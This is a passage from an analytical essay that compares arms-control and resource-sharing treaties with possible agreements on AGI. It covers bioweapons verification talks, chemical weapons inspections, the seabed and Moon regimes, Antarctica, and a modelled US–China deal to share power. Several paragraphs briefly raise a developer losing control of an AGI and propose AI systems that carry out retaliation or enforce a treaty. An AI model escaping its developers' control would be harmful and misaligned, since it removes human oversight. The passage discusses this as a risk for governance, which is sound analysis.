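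In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised people who follow the subject, because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the parties to use the political opening instead of studying the proposal's details. The proposal had few details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a long-standing observer of the talks, reports that American officials came to Geneva that December without a working paper. At a side event they discussed using AI to screen DNA orders and to help governments fill in their reports, but they hardly mentioned verification.

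The December session and another in February 2026 both ended without a final report. By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That agreement is provisional, because the group works by consensus and no paragraph is final until every country accepts the whole report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions and that the United States questioned whether any verification measures should be "legally-binding".

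Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, and it had five working days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance.

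### Inspection under the chemical convention

The chemical convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Each must declare any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and routinely visit civilian plants to check the declarations.

The OPCW uses three lists, called schedules, to decide which plants to inspect, while the general purpose criterion determines what is illegal. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists thiodiglycol under Schedule 2. A plant that makes more than one tonne of it a year must declare it, and one that makes more than ten tonnes is open to inspection. Some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals also fall under the verification rules, according to *Fundamental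 Provisions* from NACWC, the Indian authority responsible for the convention.

If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The suspected country must let the inspectors in, though it is allowed to protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's council of 41 countries can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, so no country has a veto. Yet no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Some may have feared that the accused country would request one in return, or worried that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty country.

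The convention's greatest success was eliminating declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than nine-tenths of it Russian or American, and the OPCW verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

Syria joined in September 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But Syrian forces later dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical not on any of the schedules, and in 2017 they used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the government responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote. After rebels overthrew President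 Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the chemical weapons programme, far more than his government had declared.

Russia's case also involved weapons that it had not declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019, but the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use one as a poison.

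Russia has faced modest penalties. In 2023 it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's council. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Such penalties inconvenience a great power but probably won't make it give up a weapon it wants.

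### How much of the difference inspection explains

Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspection has been vital to the OPCW and that the lack of it has undermined the biological convention. That is plausible for destroying stockpiles, since Russia and the United States could each rely on inspectors to confirm that the other was destroying its weapons. Inspection explains less about why countries gave up the weapons. Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its ageing chemical stock in 1985, eight years before the chemical convention opened for signature, although it also paid for some newer weapons.

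The weapons' limited military usefulness is a rival explanation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of AI with earlier arms control, notes that both kinds of weapon face strong taboos and that conventional weapons can do most of the same jobs. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can fight through a gas attack, and a contagious disease may spread back to the country that released it, so generals lose little by giving up such weapons. This would also explain why most countries seem to have complied with the biological convention without any inspectors. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. But nobody can be sure how many countries have cheated, because the convention provides no way to check.

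The ease of hiding biological work also matters. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent for a war, and the plants that make it are large. Germs multiply, so a government can keep a small sample and grow more later, using the same kind of equipment as a vaccine factory. Finding anthrax in a laboratory doesn't prove that the laboratory is making a weapon, because researchers need anthrax to test vaccines.

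This suggests that part of the causation runs the other way, with governments accepting inspections where inspections work well. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, describes research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that helps explain this. Inspections that show whether a country is complying also reveal military secrets, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is a primary reason why arms control fails. A chemical weapons inspector can often learn enough from samples and production records, but a biological weapons inspector may have to ask about the purpose of the research, which is closer to what companies and armies want to hide.

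Still, inspectors might have made the Soviet programme harder to sustain. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and found strong signs of weapons work, which their hosts denied. Unlike routine inspectors, they had a defector, Pasechnik, to tell them where to look. Even so, regular visits would have forced the Soviet government to hide more and take greater risks. The cases of Syria and the Novichok agents suggest that it could still have kept some of the programme secret.

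### What a purpose-based ban would do for AI

A ban based on purpose is attractive for a fast-changing technology. Unlike a threshold on AI training, a ban on using AI to design a plague would not become outdated as training methods improved. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments should regulate AI systems by their intended use and foreseeable effects, as the law of war does with weapons, instead of by the hardware used to train them.

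But the general purpose criterion depends on physical evidence of intent, such as five hundred tonnes of thiodiglycol at a small ink company. A copy of an AI model provides no such evidence. Inspectors would have to examine what people asked the model to do, and those records would contain the secrets of every company and ministry that used it.

*The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why this would make an agreement difficult. In their account, arms control is harder when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is deeply built into a country's armed forces and economy. Both are true of general-purpose AI, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes further and calls the military and civilian uses of AI inseparable.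 That is too strong for specialised systems such as missile guidance software, which has an obvious purpose, but much closer to the truth for AGI, which by definition could do both kinds of work.

A purpose-based ban also covers few accidents. Suppose a company builds an AGI to cure diseases and loses control of it. The company's purpose was peaceful throughout, so the ban would not have applied until too late, if at all. The "foreseeable effects" in *The LLM Mirage* would cover some of these cases, but experts disagree about whether loss of control is foreseeable. Governments could also exploit an exception for protective purposes by each describing its own race to superintelligence as a defence against its rivals.

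The chemical convention suggests a partial remedy, because it restricts the quantity of the most dangerous substances as well as their purpose. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for research, medicine or protection. An AI treaty could likewise ban hostile uses of any system and separately restrict the few activities that could end in loss of control, whatever the developer's reasons. The parties would have to agree on a list of these activities and revise it as the technology changed.

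## The deep seabed and the Moon: agreeing to share wealth before anyone can extract it

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons mainly aim to prevent harm. For the deep seabed and the Moon, governments tried to agree on a goal, that all countries should benefit if anyone ever mined them. They did so before anyone could mine either place at a profit, which makes these negotiations the closest precedents for agreeing to share the gains from AGI before it exists.

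### Pardo's speech

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a committee of the General Assembly that nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore, covered about a fifth of the Pacific floor (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). He cited calculations by the engineer John Mero that these held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 100 years for known reserves on land. Mero also thought a company could mine and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and get metals worth $40 to $100.

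International law at the time encouraged countries with the right technology to take the seabed for themselves, and Pardo expected a scramble larger than the colonial one for Africa and Asia. He thought a country might even seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" by controlling the seabed, and people now have a similar fear about AGI. An American congressman had already asked "why the rush?" and argued that new legal barriers would deter investment before anyone could mine. Pardo replied that governments should consider international control "before events take an irreversible course".

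Pardo wanted a treaty that would make the seabed the "common heritage of mankind". A conference of lawyers had used almost the same words that July, but his speech brought the phrase into international law. Under the older principle of freedom of the seas, nobody owns the open ocean and anyone may keep the fish they catch there. Nobody owns a common heritage either, but an international body manages its resources and all countries share the benefits. Odunton (2012), in *The United Nations Law of the Sea Convention at Thirty*, recalls that Pardo wanted poor countries to come first when governments divided any profits. Pardo also wanted to keep the arms race off the seabed, as Elisabeth Mann Borgese explains in her introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975).

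Governments dealt with weapons fastest. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to demilitarise the seabed, and a treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed was ready by 1971. Agreement was probably easier because neither country had much use for nuclear weapons there.

Countries accepted the principle of sharing seabed wealth 12 years before it became part of a treaty in 1982. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States was willing to promise a share of future profits, but not to delay mining. It voted for the declaration, but a year earlier it had voted against a resolution that told countries not to mine the seabed until an international regime existed.

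### How the Law of the Sea Convention would have shared the wealth

Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea governs "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which makes up about half of the ocean floor. Under the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, no state or company may claim any of it, and countries must not recognise such a claim. All rights to its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf.

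A company that wanted to mine needed a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. It had to propose a site big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one half to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining business. The company would know the site better than the Authority, but it had little reason to make one half worse because it might be left with that half.

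Member states would have had to finance the Enterprise's first mine with loans and guarantees. Contractors would have had to sell it their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy anything equally good on the open market.

Contractors would also have paid the Authority. Under one option, they would have owed 5% of the value of the metals in the first ten years of production and 12% after that. A mine producing metals worth $1 billion a year would have paid $50 million a year at first and $120 million a year later. Even the larger sum, divided equally among the convention's present 172 parties, would come to about $700,000 each.

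Part XI also capped seabed nickel production to protect countries that mined nickel on land. Pardo had warned in 1967 that unrestricted seabed mining would shrink the markets of countries that exported minerals. Finally, a conference would review the system 15 years after commercial mining began. If it reached no agreement within five years, three-quarters of the members could change the rules for all of them.

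### Why the United States refused

In the 1970s, American companies led several of the groups that hoped to mine nodules. One group, Ocean Management Incorporated, raised about 800 tonnes from the Pacific floor in a 1978 test. Two years later Congress passed a law that let the US government license seabed mining until a treaty took effect. Congress also created a small tax on this mining to pay for whatever sharing the treaty might require. The tax lapsed in 1990 without raising any money, because nobody had started mining commercially.

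In July 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the convention. He accepted most of it but objected to Part XI, including its production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the possibility that amendments could take effect without the US Senate's approval. He also complained that the United States would have too little influence over the Authority's decisions and that money might go to national liberation movements. Part XI does require the Authority to consider the needs of peoples who have not gained full independence.

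The United States lost little by refusing. It could still rely on the convention's navigation rules, which it regarded as customary law binding on every country. In 1984 it also agreed with seven allies not to license overlapping mine sites, which gave American companies some protection from rivals without any payment to the Authority.

Other countries that hoped to mine did sign, including France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union. The negotiators had offered early investors exclusive rights to explore sites they had already surveyed, which probably made sharing easier to accept. American companies could have had similar protection if their government had signed. So the United States must have refused partly because Reagan disliked the idea of an international body running a business and redistributing its profits.

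### What the 1994 agreement removed

By the early 1990s metal prices were too low for seabed mining to pay. The convention was due to take effect in November 1994, but most of the countries ratifying it were developing ones, and most of those that could finance the Authority or mine the seabed had not joined. Its supporters therefore agreed to rewrite Part XI. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) reaffirms that the seabed is the common heritage of mankind, but it refers to "market-oriented approaches" and overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

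| | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | Contractors have no such duty |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling on nickel | No ceiling |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the convention | Rates similar to those for mining on land, which members still have to negotiate |
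| Changes to the system | Three-quarters of members can impose them after a review | The Authority's Council must first approve them by consensus |

The 1994 agreement also guarantees a seat on the 36-member Council to the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. If the United States joined, it could use that seat to block any amendment to Part XI or any formula for sharing the revenue, since both require consensus.

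The Authority, the ban on claims and the reserved half of each site all survived. The Enterprise also survived, but it has never mined anything. According to the International Seabed Authority (2022), its own secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions until the Enterprise can operate independently.

These concessions persuaded nearly all the other industrial countries to join. They also answered most of Reagan's objections, and the Clinton administration signed the agreement. But the Senate has never voted on joining, because supporters have not secured the necessary two-thirds majority. The developing countries gave up most of what they had won in 1982, and the United States, the country they had most wanted to satisfy, still has not joined.

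### The American order of 2025 and the unfinished mining code

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters, under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, a Canadian business, applied within days through its American subsidiary. In November 2026 it expected the US regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, to decide on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced that conservation groups had sued the regulator for advancing the exploration application without letting the public see the relevant documents.

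Trump's order also asked officials to report on whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits was feasible. Such a report does not commit the United States to sharing anything, but the request is a sign that the idea has some influence even on a government that is bypassing the Authority.

The Authority has rules for exploring the seabed but none for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish the mining rules. The Authority missed the deadline. In July 2026 its Council delayed the rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. *Tiefseebergbau* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Authority's annual session had ended without agreement.

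The Council must adopt these rules by consensus, and many members don't want mining to begin. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 40 governments support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks. Their caution may be justified, but the longer the Authority goes without mining rules, the more attractive the American route becomes to companies that want to start mining.

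The Authority's members have some leverage over such a company. They must not recognise rights to minerals that anyone mines outside the system, and each must ensure that its own companies comply. The Metals Company has relied for its mining ship on Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a member of the Authority.

Two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries also hold exploration contracts with the Authority and have sued it in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first contentious proceedings brought there. The company evidently still values its rights under the system that its American application would bypass.

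The United States may have duties on the seabed even though it is outside the convention. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the convention's pollution rules can be separated from its bargain over who gets the minerals. On this view, customary law already requires the United States to prevent pollution and assess the environmental impact before it allows mining, partly because its own past practice supports those duties. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that would spread the damage beyond the area an American regulator had licensed.

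If Mathlouthi is right, a country can escape a treaty's goal of sharing benefits more easily than its rules against harm. Even those rules would be hard to enforce against the United States, because it has not accepted the jurisdiction of the convention's courts. The Authority's Council could ask for an advisory opinion, which would put pressure on the United States but not bind it.

### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

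The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon, but it does not settle whether a company may keep what it digs up there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 made the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promised to set up a regime to manage those resources once mining them was "about to become feasible". The regime would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had helped to explore the Moon.

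The Moon Agreement failed even though it contained no international mining business, production ceiling or duty to sell technology. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group that wanted people to settle in space, campaigned against it because members feared the future regime would give private investors no secure right to profit. The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed. Only 17 countries belonged to the agreement after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and none of them has launched people into space on its own.

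Putting off decisions may not avoid disputes. Negotiators could remove the specific rules in Part XI that Reagan objected to. The Moon Agreement's critics objected to rules that nobody had written yet, and its supporters had nothing definite to offer them in exchange.

In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories agree that extracting resources does not inherently amount to claiming territory. They also agree to announce "safety zones" around their operations, so that others can avoid interfering, and to share scientific data, though not profits.

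More than 60 countries had signed the Artemis Accords by early 2026, including Australia and Mexico, which are also parties to the Moon Agreement. Signing requires little of a country and may help it win a place in American missions. China and Russia have not signed and plan a lunar base of their own.

The Accords resemble the 1984 deal on seabed mine sites, in which countries that hoped to mine agreed not to interfere with each other's sites. The Accords offer little to a country that will never reach the Moon. If two countries wanted the same patch of ice at the lunar south pole, a safety zone would mostly favour whichever landed first.

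### Antarctica and the value of deciding later

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and kept the option of making their own. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the dispute without settling it. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica strengthens or weakens its claim, and no country may make a new one. The treaty also bans military activity and nuclear explosions, and any country with a vote under the treaty may send inspectors to any station at any time.

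The Antarctic Treaty does not mention minerals. From 1991, 30 years after it took effect, any voting member could call a conference to review it. A country could leave if an amendment from that conference did not take effect within two years. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that the review provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. A government that feared giving up valuable resources knew it would have a chance to reconsider.

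Forethought also points out that a country that has become stronger by the time of a review can demand better terms. Countries that foresee this may race for the stronger position, and the original deal might then collapse before the review.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty negotiated a convention in 1988 that would have allowed some mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the members banned mining instead, and no country called a review conference. The ban has no end date. From 2048, any voting member may ask for a review, but lifting the ban would require binding rules for mining and ratification by every country that had a vote in 1991. If members agreed to lift the ban and some then failed to ratify the change, a country that wanted to mine could eventually withdraw.

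The members gave up little, because nobody could mine under the Antarctic ice at a profit. Krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, are a harder test because ships already catch them. In 2024 the separate commission that manages this fishery failed to renew a rule that spread the catch across different areas. In 2025 ships reached the overall limit for the first time, and the fishery closed early. The limit still restrained countries that could profit from breaking it, but agreeing on anything stricter had become difficult.

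The Antarctic Treaty also began with only 12 countries, all of which had scientists there. In the 1980s Malaysia asked the United Nations to consider treating the continent as a common heritage, but the treaty's members refused to hand over control. They kept their agreement manageable partly by excluding most of the countries that might have asked for a share.

### Whether early agreements last

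One reading of this history is that agreements to share wealth fail once somebody can extract it. The United States supported the common heritage principle in 1970, refused the detailed version in 1982 after companies had tested mining machines, and began processing mining applications itself when mining looked practical again. The leading space powers never joined the Moon Agreement.

But no company can yet mine the seabed at a profit. Pardo was interested in what companies could do within ten years, and nearly 60 years later none has mined the Area commercially. The United States changed its position because of what it expected and who was president. Not every capable country has turned against the system. China, which holds more exploration contracts than any other country, has defended the Authority and condemned the American order.

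The record can also be read as showing that early agreement leaves a weaker settlement that lasts. No country claims to own the deep seabed, and even the American law of 1980 disclaims sovereignty over it. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts. A 2023 treaty on life in the high seas, which took effect in January 2026, extends benefit-sharing to genetic material from marine organisms.

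The second reading fits the evidence better so far. But the lasting parts of the settlement are mainly a ban on claims and a procedure for granting contracts. Seabed mining has made no profits for countries to share. In 2012 Odunton was still waiting for profitable mining to fulfil that part of Pardo's vision. According to the Maltese Foreign Ministry's *How one Maltese diplomat gave the world the law of the sea*, Pardo himself came to believe that the convention had failed to deliver its promised benefits to developing countries. A company that sold large amounts of metal under an American permit would test the settlement much more severely than anything has yet.

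Because mining technology developed slowly, governments also had time to correct their mistakes. They took 15 years to turn Pardo's speech into a convention and another 12 to rewrite Part XI, but the delay did little harm because nobody was mining. If AGI developed over a few years, a flawed agreement might fail before anyone could renegotiate it.

The seabed negotiators were only partly behind a veil of ignorance. They did not know what the nodules were worth, but they knew which countries were likely to mine them first. The United States and China may be less certain which of them will lead in AGI, and that uncertainty would give each a reason to insure itself against losing. Most other countries already know that they are behind. They could outvote the two leading countries at the United Nations, as developing countries outvoted the richer states in 1982, but the developing countries then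 found that they needed those states' money and technology.

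## The proposal for a US–China deal to share power before AGI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) describes a deal in which the United States and China would each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. Because neither country knows which of them will win the race, the deal would insure both against losing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The countries would have to make the promise before either has superintelligence, because the one that got it would no longer have an incentive to share.

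Moorhouse worked out the argument in a March 2026 essay for Forethought. He assumes that, without a deal, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage and take nearly everything. Neither country knows which one will win, but they agree on the odds. Both are also risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average result. The argument also treats each country as a single decision-maker.

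The two governments would negotiate behind something like a veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing a society's rules without knowing their place in it. He showed in 1955 that if they maximise their expected utility, they will choose rules that maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. John Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. The American and Chinese governments are behind only a partial veil, since they know who is ahead today. Still, the less they know about who will win, the less the terms should depend on which of them is stronger.

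### A guaranteed half or a gamble

In Moorhouse's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. The winner of a race would control 10,000 and the loser would fall to 1. Each country values resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0.

At even odds, the race has an expected value of 2, the same as receiving 100 units for certain. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

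The odds don't have to be even. If the United States has a probability p of winning, the race is worth as much to it as a certain 10^(4p) units. It will accept half of the resources as long as

10^(4p) ≤ 5,000, or p ≤ log₁₀(5,000) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.92

China's chance of winning is 1 − p, so it will accept half as long as p is at least about 0.08. This wide range helps the argument because the odds probably favour the United States, whose companies have better models and far more computing power.

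Outside that range the two countries can still make a deal, but a very unequal one. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country has received the least it would accept:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
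| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Moorhouse also shows that both countries should expect the surplus to shrink. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance today, and news next year is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 70%. The surplus would be 6,016 at 90% and 9,353 at 70%, for an average of 7,685, which is less than today's 8,409. The surplus falls faster the further the odds are from even, so a move away from even odds reduces it by more than an equal move back increases it.

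Both countries can gain by signing early, even though the leader might still want to hold out for better terms. The country that is behind can offer the leader a larger share now, taken from the surplus that would be lost without an early deal.

Countries lose less by waiting than the fall in the surplus suggests, though, because they will still have 10,000 units to divide if they sign next year. Suppose the odds are even today and will move to 90% in favour of one country or the other, and that the two always share the surplus equally. If they wait, the country that pulls ahead will get 6,989 units and the other 3,011. Each country values that prospect the same as a guaranteed 4,587 units, compared with 5,000 from signing today. The loss is about 8%, although the surplus falls by 39%. The loss is much larger if one country wins outright before they sign, so the case for hurrying depends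 mostly on how suddenly a country could win.

### Whether the premises hold

The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar puzzle about war. Since wars are costly, there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two people dividing $100 who can each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would rather accept a split such as $60 and $40. But if each is certain of winning, each demands at least $80, so they can't agree.

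Overconfidence is less of an obstacle to a deal in Moorhouse's example. Each country could believe it had a 90% chance of winning and still accept an even split, because losing would be so terrible. The deal fails only if they are even more confident than that.

Governments may be unable to correct each other's mistakes about their chances of winning. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but it couldn't convince the Russians of its chances without revealing how it planned to win. A government with a secret AI system would have the same difficulty. Showing the system to a rival might prove that the government was ahead, but it might also help the rival copy or sabotage the system.

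Fearon finds it plausible that most leaders are risk-averse about losing territory and power, though Hitler may have been an exception. Whether they would accept a deal also depends on how risk-averse they are. If each country valued resources in proportion to their square root, which is a milder form of risk aversion, both would accept an even split only when the odds were between about 30% and 70%. A country indifferent to risk would gain nothing from insurance. Some leaders might also refuse on principle to guarantee half of the future to a political system they consider evil.

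Treating each country as a single person also overlooks conflicts within it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how domestic factions that can't make binding promises to one another may take their country into a war that a unified state would avoid. An AI deal could fail for a similar reason. Suppose it benefited the United States as a whole but cost American AI companies half their expected profits. The government could promise to compensate them, but the companies might fight the deal anyway because a later government could break that promise.

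It is also doubtful that the winner would take everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them. Such a lead could be hard to keep, because AI companies can't yet stop well-resourced governments from stealing their models. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might create a larger lead, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems.

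If the loser of the race kept 1,000 units and the winner had 9,000, a race at even odds would be worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 3,000 units, instead of 100. Both would accept an even split only if each country's chance of winning were between about 27% and 73%. The winner would also gain less by breaking the deal. The deal is therefore most valuable when the loser would keep very little, which is also when it is hardest to enforce.

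Moorhouse's example also leaves out the possibility that a race ruins both countries. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, this danger could persuade even a country with an 80% chance of winning to join a treaty, depending on how much it valued winning. But in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both countries expect to lose by racing, yet race because coming second would be worse. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses would probably fail because they leave those incentives unchanged. A promise to share power would improve the position of whoever came second, as long as that country believed the promise.

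### Why the winner would break its promise

Suppose the two countries agree on an even split and the United States later becomes certain of winning. It can keep its promise and have 5,000 units, or break it and have 10,000. This is the commitment problem again, because the winner would be too strong to punish and China can foresee that before it signs.

Powell shows that the same problem underlies several kinds of war. A state that will soon be stronger can't credibly promise its rival a generous share later, so the rival may attack while it still has the advantage. In a simple version of Powell's model, with states that care enough about the future, this happens if

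increase in the rising state's chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed by war) > share destroyed by war

If war destroyed 20% of what the two states were fighting over, an increase of more than 25 percentage points would be enough to cause it. If war destroyed half or more, no increase would be enough. This is somewhat reassuring about the United States and China, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than half. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI might locate missiles and nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike seem less suicidal. Sabotage would also destroy much less than war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before a country develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

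Fearon points out that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised to show restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

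A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of what makes it strong. A country that was ahead in AI might send its rival advanced chips or share its models. But the chips or models would make the rival more powerful, and it might use them to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more concessions. Powell describes later work by Fearon in which states avoid this problem by making concessions so small that each one barely changes the balance of power. This approach would be impossible if one more step in AI development gave a country a decisive advantage.

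### Ways to hold the winner to the deal

Moorhouse suggests that the two countries could grow in step. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate, and each would lose more from the end of cooperation than it could gain by cheating once. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on similar reasoning. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles.

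The deal works only if each country can see what the other has and no single violation is decisive. Fearon illustrates the second condition with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on retaliating, however long they expect to live near each other, because the one who is shot will be dead. Moorhouse acknowledges that a country might secretly develop whatever it needed to break away from the deal.

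Another option is to agree in stages. The first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate over the rest towards the end of that period. Each country would lose less if it had misjudged what it wanted. But as with the Antarctic review clause, the balance of power may have changed by then. A country that had become 99% likely to win would demand at least 91% of the remaining resources, so the deal would stop insuring the other country once it was likely to lose.

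AI might make stronger commitments possible. Each country could authorize an AI system to retaliate against violations, even when retaliation no longer served the country's interests. The Soviet Union built a crude version of this, known as Dead Hand, to ensure a nuclear response if an attack killed its leaders. An AI system could match its response to the size of the violation. A country could even install a system to damage its own infrastructure if it cheated. Its rival would have to verify that the system would do this and contained no hidden exception.

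The two countries could also build an impartial, AI-controlled military force strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have ruled the world. Moorhouse hopes they could make its AI tamper-proof and check its motives together, but current methods of understanding AI systems are not reliable enough for this. More gradually, the two countries could merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, or develop AI jointly.

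*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses ways a country that leads in AI could reassure the others, including more familiar ones. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI models' behavior specifications. It could also use hardware to avoid developing certain capabilities, or change the rules on who in government may use powerful AI and how. A government that became strong enough to ignore sanctions could reverse many of these measures, but they may still be useful earlier, while its rivals are trying to judge its intentions and can respond if it changes course.

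Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because countries could combine several methods. He notes that a deal doesn't have to be certain to hold. Suppose a country would get 5,000 units if the deal held and 1 if its rival betrayed it. If it had an even chance of winning a race, it should sign only if it thought the deal was more than 54% likely to hold. If its chance of winning were 80%, it would need to be about 87% confident. The leading country may therefore need stronger enforcement than the weaker one before it should sign.

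### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

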